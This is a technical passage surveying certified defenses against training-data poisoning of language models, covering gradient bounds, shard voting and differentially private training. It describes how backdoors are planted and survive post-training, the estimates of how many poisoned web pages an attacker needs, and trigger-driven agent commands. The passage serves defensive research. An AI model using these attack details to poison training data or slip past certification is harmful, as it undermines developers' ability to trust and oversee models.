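These results show that certified fine-tuning can work on realistic tasks, but the trained parts are tiny compared with a language model. PilotNet's dense layers have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. A language model with 4,096 features per token and a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 410 million weights in its last layer alone. A language model also has to select each token in its output, while the retinal classifier selects between two answers once per input.

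### Frozen features and adapters

Abstract Gradient Training has come closest to being applied to a language model in a test on film reviews. Sosnin and colleagues fed each review through GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained a small network on the resulting features to predict whether the review was positive. They used the certificates to reduce the noise needed to keep the training data private. The certified network only classifies text, and GPT-2 itself was not changed.

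*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradient training. Its method relies on CLIP, a model that places images and their descriptions in a shared feature space. To classify a new image, the method measures the image's distance to a few labelled examples of each class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It combines this average with the image's distance to the class's written name, which the attacker can't alter.

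Discarding the extremes limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the distances to ten examples are 1 through 10, and the method drops the three largest and three smallest. The average of the remaining four is 5.5. An attacker who replaces two examples can push that average down to 3.5 or up to 7.5, but no further. On one image benchmark, Lai and colleagues certified 92% accuracy against three arbitrarily poisoned examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method that ignores the written names. Because each class has only a few examples, even three poisoned ones are a sizeable share of the data.

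Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of two thin tables with 65,536 entries in total, 0.4% of the original number. LoRA therefore leaves fewer parameters to bound, but the problem is no longer convex, because the two tables being trained are multiplied together. If the adapter changes early layers, the uncertainty also passes through all the later layers.

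Nobody appears to have published useful parameter bounds for LoRA training of a language model. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify models with adapters, but they do so by training many adapters on separate data and taking a vote among their outputs. An adapter's small size does not protect it from attack. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters, which people share by the hundreds of thousands on public sites.

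### When the base model is already poisoned

All these certificates compare fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. If that model already contains a backdoor, every model in the comparison may inherit it. The proof is still valid, but it only shows that tampering with the fine-tuning data could not have changed the answer, so a malicious answer can be certified as stable.

Assuming that the base model is clean is risky. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* gives CLIP as an example of a model vulnerable to poisoning, since an attacker can buy expired or unused web domains that supply its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a poisoned web comment would reach a language model's training set. About 3.4% of sampled pages had comment sections, 71.9% of inserted comments survived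 text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give about a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

The strongest evidence that such poison can survive post-training comes from the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues. They post-trained their poisoned models in three stages, using only clean data:

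1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers.
2. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, it learned to favour the better of two answers, based on human safety preferences.
3. In reinforcement learning, it practised command-line tasks that a program could check.

With the most effective trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, again allowing 32 attempts per prompt. A trigger made of rare characters was less effective but still worked after each stage, on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of prompts.

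The success rate was low before post-training because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor then appeared. An auditor who certified only the fine-tuning stage could have correctly found that the data was clean and still approved a compromised agent.

Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. Clean training may teach a model how to use tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them. These results come from poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, but the attack sometimes worked on the 4-billion-parameter model even at 0.0005%. But the larger models in the web-comment study kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic safety training,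 and left that question to future work. Frontier developers do much more post-training than was done in any of these experiments, and no public test shows whether it removes such backdoors.

Restricting fine-tuning to make it certifiable may also make it worse at removing poison from the base model. A short run that changes only the last layer leaves in place everything the earlier layers learned. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies the related problem of backdoors that remain in the pretrained weights after a user trains an adapter on clean data, and looks for ways to make the adapter overwrite them.

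### How much a few layers can control

Even with a clean base, a certificate for the last few layers is useful only if training those layers can produce the behaviour the developer wants. Ghitu and Wicker provide some evidence on this from a model with a billion parameters and 16 layers, which had to choose the right software tool for a request. It was right 40% of the time without fine-tuning, 54% after adapting the last three layers, and 67% after adapting all the layers. Adapting the last three layers therefore achieved about half the gain of adapting them all, although these figures come from voting ensembles whose members were each trained on only 100 examples.

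Training only the last layer may be enough for some safety behaviours. Ghitu and Wicker note that many attacks on finished models work by changing the first word of an answer, for instance from "Sorry" to "Sure". If the frozen features already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a last layer could learn to refuse the right ones. Teaching an agent to stay within its instructions over a long task would be harder this way, because the last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers have computed and can't recover a relevant distinction that they don't represent.

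A more modest option is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier on the frozen features and block any request it flags. The distance bound for a last layer would apply to this classifier, so an auditor could certify many of its decisions with little compute. But a backdoor in the base model could make harmful requests containing its trigger look harmless, and the classifier would then approve them.

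### When the model generates its own training data

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO normally learn from a fixed dataset, so an auditor can define which changes an attacker could make to it. Reinforcement learning, now a major part of frontier post-training, doesn't work this way. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next attempts, so one altered reward or task changes the data for every later step. There is therefore no fixed dataset D from which to define the permitted versions T(D).

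With all random choices fixed, an auditor could in principle treat the model's writing as part of the training program and bound it too. But a tiny change in the parameters can produce a completely different text. Suppose the program writes "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the model's probability of "yes", and the number drawn is 0.505. If the probability is 0.50 in the clean run and 0.51 after one reward is altered, the clean run writes "no" and the altered run writes "yes". The rest of the two answers may then differ completely.

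Long answers make this worse. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. The auditor would soon have to treat most of each batch as if the attacker had written it. Clipping the gradients would keep the bound finite, but the bound would be little better than the one clipping gives for any data.

The scoring can also magnify a small change. Hu and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores within the group. If eight attempts all fail and score 0, the model learns nothing from the task. If an attacker changes one of those scores to 1, GRPO subtracts the new average, 0.125, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.33. The failed attempt with the false score gets a weight of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each,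 so training pushes the model strongly towards that failed attempt.

Rewards that a program computes are harder to tamper with than human ratings, so the attacker's budget may be smaller. But an attacker could also tamper with the tasks and the checking programs, so a certificate would have to cover changes to them too.

### Attackers who watch the model learn

When a developer keeps updating a model with users' feedback, an attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. With a fixed clean dataset, the box of possible parameter values that Abstract Gradient Training computes covers such an attacker, because every step allows for the worst change the attacker could cause at any point in the box. But the box widens as training continues, so it would keep widening for as long as the developer keeps updating the model.

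Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead assume that examples arrive one at a time. Each example has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who knows the model's whole history and can choose any example from a stated set. Otherwise, it comes from a clean source that never changes. The certificate bounds the average harm over an unlimited run.

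The proof uses a function V that assigns a number to every possible setting of the parameters θ. If θ′ is the setting after the next update, then for a suitable V

long-run average harm ≤ max of [expected V(θ′) − V(θ) + harm(θ)],

where the maximum is over all settings θ and all examples the attacker may choose. Over a long run, the rises and falls in V average out to zero, which leaves only the harm. Any suitable V gives a valid bound, and the task is to find one that makes it small.

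A variant of the ten-label example shows how well this can work. One label now arrives per step, and the update is θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1y. Clean labels are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the label on 10% of steps, anywhere from 0 to 1, and wants to pull θ below 0.6, so the harm is 0.6 − θ. Take V(θ) = −10θ. The expected change in V is then θ minus the expected label, and adding the harm cancels θ:

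0.6 − expected label.

The expected label is at least 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, so the average harm is at most 0.06. An attacker who always sends 0 causes exactly this much harm, so the bound is exact for a run of any length, whereas the box in the original example became vacuous at step 19.

Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for V and let a solver find the best one. They applied this to linear classifiers and to estimating an average, with up to 20 dimensions in the experiments. On pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, they computed certificates for attackers who control 1% to 5% of the examples. The harm from the three kinds of attack they tried always stayed below the certified limit. They also used the certificates to choose learning rates and penalties that make training more robust. They tuned these on related datasets because a developer rarely knows the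 clean data in advance.

Their closest experiment to language-model training concerns a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. They extracted features with a frozen BERT model and trained a linear model on them to predict ratings for helpfulness and correctness. The certificate covers this linear model but not the language model that would later learn from its scores. It also limits only average harm, so it can't guarantee any single answer.

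The assumption of an unchanging clean source excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where even the honest data depends on the current model. The general inequality could include that dependence, but Bose and colleagues have no practical way to compute the bound for deep networks. They suggest that AI systems might help find a suitable V, since AI has already found similar functions that prove the stability of physical systems. With such a V, training length would no longer be an obstacle, but someone would still have to prove the inequality for every parameter setting the model could reach. For a large nonconvex network, that may be as hard as bounding the training run.

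## Training many models on separate data and taking a vote

Gradient bounds have to track what poisoned data could do to a model at every step of training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this by having the developer split the data into disjoint parts, called shards, train a separate model on each, and answer every question by a vote among the models. One planted example can influence only the model whose shard contains it. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls that model's vote.

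### How a vote certifies an answer

Suppose 100 models vote on a question, 60 for A and 40 for B. An attacker who controls one of the A voters can make it vote B, which cuts A's lead by 2. Because the models train on separate data, changing k examples affects at most k models and cuts the lead by at most 2k. A lead of at least 2k + 1 therefore guarantees that k changes can't alter the answer. The lead here is 20, so the answer is safe against 9 changes, but 10 could produce a tie.

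A change means adding or removing one example. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong in a different shard.

This argument holds for any loss, including nonconvex ones, any optimiser and any number of steps, whether 3 or 3.5 million. It also holds however sensitive training is to small changes, because the proof already assumes the attacker fully controls any model trained on poisoned data.

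The shards must be truly separate. Levine and Feizi assign each example to a shard using a hash of that example's content alone. Adding or removing one example therefore never moves another, whereas in an ordinary run a planted document can shift the rest of the data by one place. If a planted document causes a filter to drop other documents, each dropped document counts as a further change.

Leaks between shards are easy to overlook. Levine and Feizi borrowed a training recipe that scaled images using statistics from the whole training set, so they had to recompute those statistics within each shard. A language model's token vocabulary and data filters would cause the same problem unless the developer built them from trusted text.

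Training must also be repeatable, so that an untouched shard always gives the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix a random seed for each shard. On hardware that doesn't repeat exactly, an ensemble retrained on clean data might vote differently by chance, but at most k of the actual votes would still come from models trained on poisoned data.

The vote also helps against backdoors with unknown triggers. The developer can count the votes on each prompt as it arrives, including any trigger. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, k planted examples could not have changed it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data.

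That 2023 paper treats Levine and Feizi's scheme as representative of a wider family. Some other schemes in that family train models on random, overlapping samples of the data, and their guarantees hold only with high probability.

### The price in accuracy

More shards allow a larger lead, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of changes at which the vote still certifies the right answer for half of the test images.

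| Data | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On the digits, models trained on 20 images each are right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. On the photographs, which are harder, going from 50 shards to 250 lowers the certified budget because the weaker models disagree more and the winning label's lead shrinks.

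Sosnin and colleagues compared voting with their own method, Abstract Gradient Training, on MNIST, for an attacker who can only flip labels. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every setting they tested. It used 3,000 models, which they estimate took about 20 hours to train, while Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's timings imply that training the models would take 8 to 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and they can be trained in parallel. The ensemble also takes 3,000 times as much storage as a single model. Abstract Gradient Training's bounds apply to one model trained in the usual way (here a small linear one), while voting's guarantees apply only to an ensemble built for the purpose.

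### Getting more from the same votes

A simple vote ignores how the models score the answers they didn't choose. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two most popular answers it scores higher.

Suppose 100 models give A 40 votes, B 35, C 15 and D 10. A leads by 5, which certifies it against 2 changed votes. If 20 of the 25 models that chose C or D prefer A to B, A wins a run-off against B by 60 to 40, a lead that withstands 9 changed votes. The auditor also has to rule out attacks on the first round. Knocking A out of the top two would take 13 changed votes, and replacing B with C would take at least 10, so A is still certified against 9.

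On three image datasets, the largest gains in certified accuracy from run-offs ranged from 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead lets the shards overlap, using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. This strengthens the certificate but requires many more models. In some cases, Rezaei and colleagues got better results from run-offs on shards that did not overlap, with about 1/32 of the training computation.

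Certifying many answers together can also give a stronger guarantee. An attacker has to choose which shards to poison before the questions arrive, but a separate certificate for each answer has to hold even if the attacker could choose different shards for each question. Suppose three models classify three images, and each image has two correct votes and a different dissenter. An attacker could change the result for any one image by corrupting one of the two models that classified it correctly, so no result can be certified separately. But corrupting a single model can't change all three results, so at least one will stay correct.

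A collective certificate gives the number of answers that survive a given number of changes to the training data, but not which answers they are. *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi's thesis from Imperial College London, computes these certificates with mixed-integer programming. Together with run-offs and some extra training, they certified 33.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 20 changes, compared with 19.5% for simple voting.

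### Voting on text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have the models vote on one token at a time. All the models continue from the winning token, then vote again. If each of the first ten tokens wins by at least 2k + 1 votes, k changes can't alter any of them. The first token stays the same, so the untouched models are given the same text when they vote on the second, and so on.

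They call this property, that no token changes, stability. It is often stricter than necessary, because an answer can begin with "To" instead of "You" and be equally harmless. They therefore define a second property, validity, which means that the attacker can't induce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts the votes an attacker would need to change to make a chosen token win. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request, with 10 votes for "Sorry", 9 for "I" and 1 for "Sure". Changing one vote from "Sorry" to "I" puts "I" ahead, so the word isn't stable. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to overtake both other words, which takes the fewest changes if each vote comes from whichever word is ahead. After five changes, "Sure" is still behind, with 6 votes to the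 others' 7 each, so validity holds against five changes although stability fails against one.

However, someone has to specify the harmful output in advance. A certificate that the model won't produce one particular sentence of advice about bleach and ammonia doesn't cover the same advice in different words.

### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test was on choosing software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. With 500 shards, this number could be at most about 250.

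The ensemble was 67% accurate, and its wrong choices can be certified as easily as its right ones. The high budgets mean that, on at least half of the requests, nearly all the models agreed. They probably agreed partly because they all started from the same pretrained model, which must be clean for the certificate to hold.

Training all 500 models and putting them to use took less than two hours on one graphics processor. On one processor, the 500 models took 150 seconds to produce each answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running them in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay. Adapting only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered the median budget to 163.

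### Certified preference tuning

Ghitu and Wicker also certified direct preference optimisation, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They divided it into 20 shards and used models with one, two and four billion parameters. With 20 voters, the largest possible budget is 9.

The table shows how many tokens the researchers could certify on average for the largest model. For validity, they gave the models the beginning of a harmful answer and checked whether poisoning could make the vote continue it. The last column uses a collective certificate.

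| Changes (k) | Stability, simple vote | Stability, run-off | Validity, one prompt at a time | Validity, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 21.8 | 24.9 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 21.2 |

The smaller models gave broadly similar results. Even against a single change, the certified text is only a few words long, because certification stops at the first close vote. Validity can be certified for much longer text, because a model that disagrees with the winning token rarely votes for the harmful one.

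Voting on whole five-token phrases cut the computation needed for validity checks to about a fifth, with similar guarantees. Later phrases were easier to certify than earlier ones because the models tended to give the same stock refusals.

Ghitu and Wicker write that, according to their certificates, supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference optimisation. The tool-calling models, which used supervised fine-tuning, came much closer to the largest possible budget. But this is weak evidence about the training methods, because the two experiments also differed in the models, the number of shards and the task. The task matters because models are more likely to agree when they choose from a limited set of tools than when they write freely.

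They also tried a real attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase made the model mention a chosen topic or company. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, which fell to 5.7% with the ensemble. No certificate covers this case, because that much poisoned data would reach every shard. Some of the protection may come from shorter training, since each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

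The paper describes the delay in answering as an open challenge. It also lists attacks through the prompt and triggered backdoors as problems that its framework doesn't solve by itself. The certified lengths come from ordinary test prompts, and the votes might be much closer on a prompt that contains a trigger.

### What 501 shards would mean for pretraining

Since 250 planted documents are enough to install a backdoor in ordinary pretraining, a useful certificate for a frontier model should cover at least that many. This requires a lead of 501 votes, so at least 501 models are needed even if they always agree. If the attacker can alter existing documents instead of adding new ones, the minimum rises to 1,001.

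Splitting a corpus of 15 trillion tokens into 501 shards leaves about 30 billion tokens for each model. At the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Split the same way, that corpus would be enough for models of about 3.2 billion parameters each.

The ensemble is limited by data rather than computation. By the same rule, one model trained on the whole corpus would have 750 billion parameters, and training it would take about 500 times as much computation as training the entire ensemble. A developer could use that extra computation to train larger models or make repeated passes over each shard, but each model would still learn from only the same 30 billion tokens.

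Voting can't fully make up for this. It works well when each model is unreliable but usually leans towards the right answer, as on the handwritten digits. But if a task is beyond all the small models, their vote will fail too. Rare knowledge is a particular problem because a fact that appears in 100 documents can reach at most 100 of the 501 models, and the others may outvote them.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If an attacker can delete 250 documents, no method can certify a fact that only 100 documents contain, unless the model can infer it from the rest of the data. If a learner needs n examples to answer a question reliably, a corpus of N examples can supply about N/n shards, and a unanimous vote certifies against roughly half that many changes. This matches the limit in Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture up to a constant factor.

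### Ways to relax the limit

Run-offs can't reduce the minimum of 501 models, because even a unanimous vote needs that many. When the models disagree, run-offs bring the certified budget closer to the maximum.

Using shards only in post-training helps much more. All the voters can then start from one large pretrained model, and 100 examples each may be enough, as in the tool-calling test. Levine and Feizi found a similar effect on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can only flip labels. They learned image features from all the unlabelled images, then divided only the labels among 1,000 shards. The vote was right 89% of the time instead of 44.5%, and half of the test images were safe against 392 flipped labels. Both approaches depend on the shared pretrained model or image features being clean.

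Voting could also cover reinforcement learning, which gradient bounds handle badly because the model generates its own training data. If each model trains only on the tasks and rewards in its own shard, the data it generates stays within that shard, and the usual rule applies. A reward model trained on ratings from all the shards would break this separation, so each shard would need its own reward model. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model.

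A developer could also assign documents to shards by hashing their web domain instead of their text, so that all the pages from one site go to the same model. An attacker who fills one site with thousands of poisoned pages then controls only one vote. This method gives much less protection against someone who posts comments on many sites, and the shards might differ greatly in size.

Some developers may prefer to train experts on separate data and combine them into one system. Separate training isn't enough for a certificate, because how the system combines the experts also matters. If a router sends each question to a single expert, one poisoned expert can decide the answer. If the developer averages the experts' weights, a poisoned one can affect every answer. Experts in different subjects can't easily check each other by voting, since few of them know the answer to any one question.

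The remaining idea is to combine voting with gradient bounds. The vote rule assumes that one planted example gives the attacker full control of a model, which is usually far too pessimistic. If bounds on a model's training show that 9 changes in its shard can't alter its vote, the attacker needs at least 10 to control it. An attacker with 250 documents could then control at most 25 models, so 51 shards would be enough. Each would hold about 290 billion tokens, enough for a model of nearly 15 billion parameters.

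Ooi tested this combination on the two-dimensional half-moons data, using Abstract Gradient Training for the bounds within each shard. With 20 models and up to 5 changes, it certified 99% of the test region, compared with 85% for voting alone. But with 50,000 training points in total and up to 20 changes, the certified share fell from 93% for one model to 87% for five and 82% for ten. Smaller shards loosened the gradient bounds, which outweighed the benefit of more voters. When each model had 10,000 points of its own, adding models helped.

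Language-model shards would be large enough to avoid that problem. But someone would have to calculate a bound for pretraining a 15-billion-parameter model on 290 billion tokens, and voting is attractive mainly because it avoids such calculations.

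## Probabilistic guarantees from randomised training

Voting limits poisoning by keeping each planted example away from most of the models. Differentially private training protects a single model that learns from all the data. It adds random noise to every update, so that the effect of a few examples is hard to tell apart from chance. This gives a statistical guarantee that tampering with a few examples can't have made any particular outcome much more probable, though it may still have changed the model's behaviour.

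Researchers developed this kind of training for privacy. If one person's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome, nobody can learn much about that record from the model. The same limit on influence applies to a record that an attacker has planted.

### Clipping and noise

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Draw each batch at random, including every example independently with a small probability q.
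2. Compute each example's gradient. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Update the parameters with this noisy sum, and repeat.

A separate program, called an accountant, works out the guarantee for the whole run from q, σ and the number of steps.

For any given parameters, one example can shift the sum by at most C. If σ is large enough, the noisy sum has nearly the same distribution with and without that example. The data affects the model only through these noisy sums, so the proof doesn't have to track how the parameters change afterwards, and it holds even if the loss is nonconvex and training is chaotic.

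In the earlier example of a loss with two valleys, an attacker's push of 0.002 in the first step sent the model to the left valley instead of the right one. If the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to that step, the model ends in the left valley 46% of the time without the push and 54% of the time with it. Neither the push nor the clean data then determines which valley the model reaches.

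Long runs also weaken these guarantees less than they weaken interval bounds. If an attacker pushes the same way at every step, the total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. Over 100,000 steps, the push therefore grows by a factor of about 316 relative to the noise, whereas the width of an interval bound can grow exponentially.

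### From one example to many

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set E of possible outcomes,

P(outcome in E after training on S) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in E after training on S′) + δ.

The probabilities cover only the random choices made in training. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee.

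To cover k changed examples, apply the inequality k times, changing one example each time. If an outcome has probability p after clean training, its probability after one change is at most e^ε p + δ. After two changes it is at most e^ε(e^ε p + δ) + δ, and after k changes it is at most

e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose ε = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance in clean training. With five changes (k = 5), the factor e^(kε) is about 22,000, so the probability stays below about 2.3%. With seven changes, the factor is 1.2 million and the bound exceeds 100%. In ordinary pretraining, 250 planted documents installed a backdoor. With that many changes, the factor is e^500, or about 10²¹⁷.

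Developers often accept a larger ε when they fine-tune. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses values of 8 and 16. At ε = 8, changing one example can raise a small probability by a factor of about 3,000, and changing two can raise it by a factor of about nine million.

### A privately pretrained language model

Google has shown that a guarantee of this kind can cover an entire pretraining run. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13-trillion-token data mixture of an earlier Google model. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

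The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole documents. Google's training program split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. In the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues, the planted documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so each would take up two or three sequences even without repetition.

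The model is much weaker than an ordinary one of the same size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts VaultGemma level with non-private models from about five years earlier. Training it also took far more computation. It ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, processing some 53 trillion tokens in total. At the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could train an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, because large batches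 average out the noise.

Nobody appears to have published a language model larger than VaultGemma that was privately pretrained from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also uses VaultGemma as its example.

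The guarantee weakens quickly when the same content appears in many sequences. Google tested about a million training samples and found none that VaultGemma had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for a non-private model trained by a similar recipe. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences. Sinha and McKenna say that the model can generally learn a fact if many sequences contain it. An attacker who plants hundreds of documents creates this kind of repetition.

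Private training may still stop some attacks that the proof doesn't cover. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that private training prevented poisoned models from directly reproducing other people's secrets, but not from leaking them through more indirect probing.

### How much tighter accounting helps

The rule for k changes is loose because it summarises a whole run by one pair of numbers, ε and δ, and then assumes the worst run that fits them. Dong and colleagues propose a fuller description. They measure how hard it is to tell from the trained model whether a given example was in the data. In Gaussian differential privacy, this is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a bell curve is centred at 0 or at μ. For k changed examples, μ becomes kμ, and a probability p rises to at most

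Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ has μ of about 0.33. With five changes, a one-in-a-million outcome then stays below 0.1%, compared with 2.3% under the general rule. With ten changes the limit is about 7%.

An accountant can give a still tighter bound by using the details of the run. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) uses the fact that k planted examples rarely land in the same batch. The number in a batch follows a binomial distribution, so the method compares pure noise with noise shifted by that random number, then combines the results from all the steps. In one example with 2,000 steps, a standard tool that used the general rule returned an infinite ε for nine or more changes, partly because of numerical problems that the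 new method avoids.

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough calculation of this kind. Suppose training drew on nine billion sequences, fewer than 13 trillion tokens would fill, which makes the estimate cautious. Then q is about 0.000058, and σ was 0.614. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to Ganesh's comparison gives

new probability ≤ √p × e^(M/2), with M ≈ T(kq)²(e^(1/σ²) − 1),

where T is the number of steps. For k = 30, M is about 4, including a small correction for batches that contain two or three planted sequences. The limit is then 0.001 × e², or about 0.75%. The chance that four or more ever share a batch adds only about 3 in 100 million.

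The table compares the three methods for an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance in clean training.

| Planted sequences | General rule | Gaussian, same ε and δ | VaultGemma's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 10 | vacuous | 7.3% | 0.13% |
| 30 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.75% |
| 250 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

Better accounting thus raises the useful budget from about five sequences to a few dozen without changing the model. It can't raise the budget to 250 for every possible outcome, because an attacker with that many sequences could control some of them. One example is a parameter that only adds up its updates. Training would draw the 250 planted sequences about 1,440 times in total, and each draw could push the parameter by up to one unit. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only about 194 units, so the attacker could shift the parameter by more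 than seven standard deviations. That is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome nearly certain.

A real backdoor may be much harder to install than this, but proving that would require facts about the network. Private training is attractive because it doesn't depend on such facts.

By the same calculation, increasing the noise to σ = 2 and leaving everything else unchanged would keep the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome below 2% for 250 planted sequences. To cover 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, σ would have to be about 5, eight times VaultGemma's value. Larger batches wouldn't make up for the extra noise, because they average it out but also draw the planted sequences more often, so the attacker gains as much as the developer. The developer has to accept noisier updates or collect more data, and nobody has measured how well a language model would perform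 at such noise levels.

### Certificates from many randomised runs

A developer can also use randomness to certify individual answers. Randomised smoothing does this by adding random noise many times and using the most common answer. Researchers first applied it to the inputs of finished models. RAB, an early extension to backdoor attacks, adds noise to the training examples and trains a separate model on each noisy copy of the dataset. BagFlip trains models on random samples of the data with some values randomly flipped. Each method needs a proof designed for its kind of noise.

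*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general recipe. For each source of randomness, it computes the privacy profile δ(ε), the smallest δ that holds at each value of ε. Existing privacy software can then combine the profiles of different sources, such as DP-SGD in training and noise on the test image. If the most common answer has probability at least p₁ and every other answer at most p₂, the most common answer can't change as long as

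max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

Ordinary voting is a special case. Choosing one of N shards at random has the profile δ = R/N for R changes and ε ≥ 0. The condition then becomes p₁ − p₂ > 2R/N, which is the usual voting rule.

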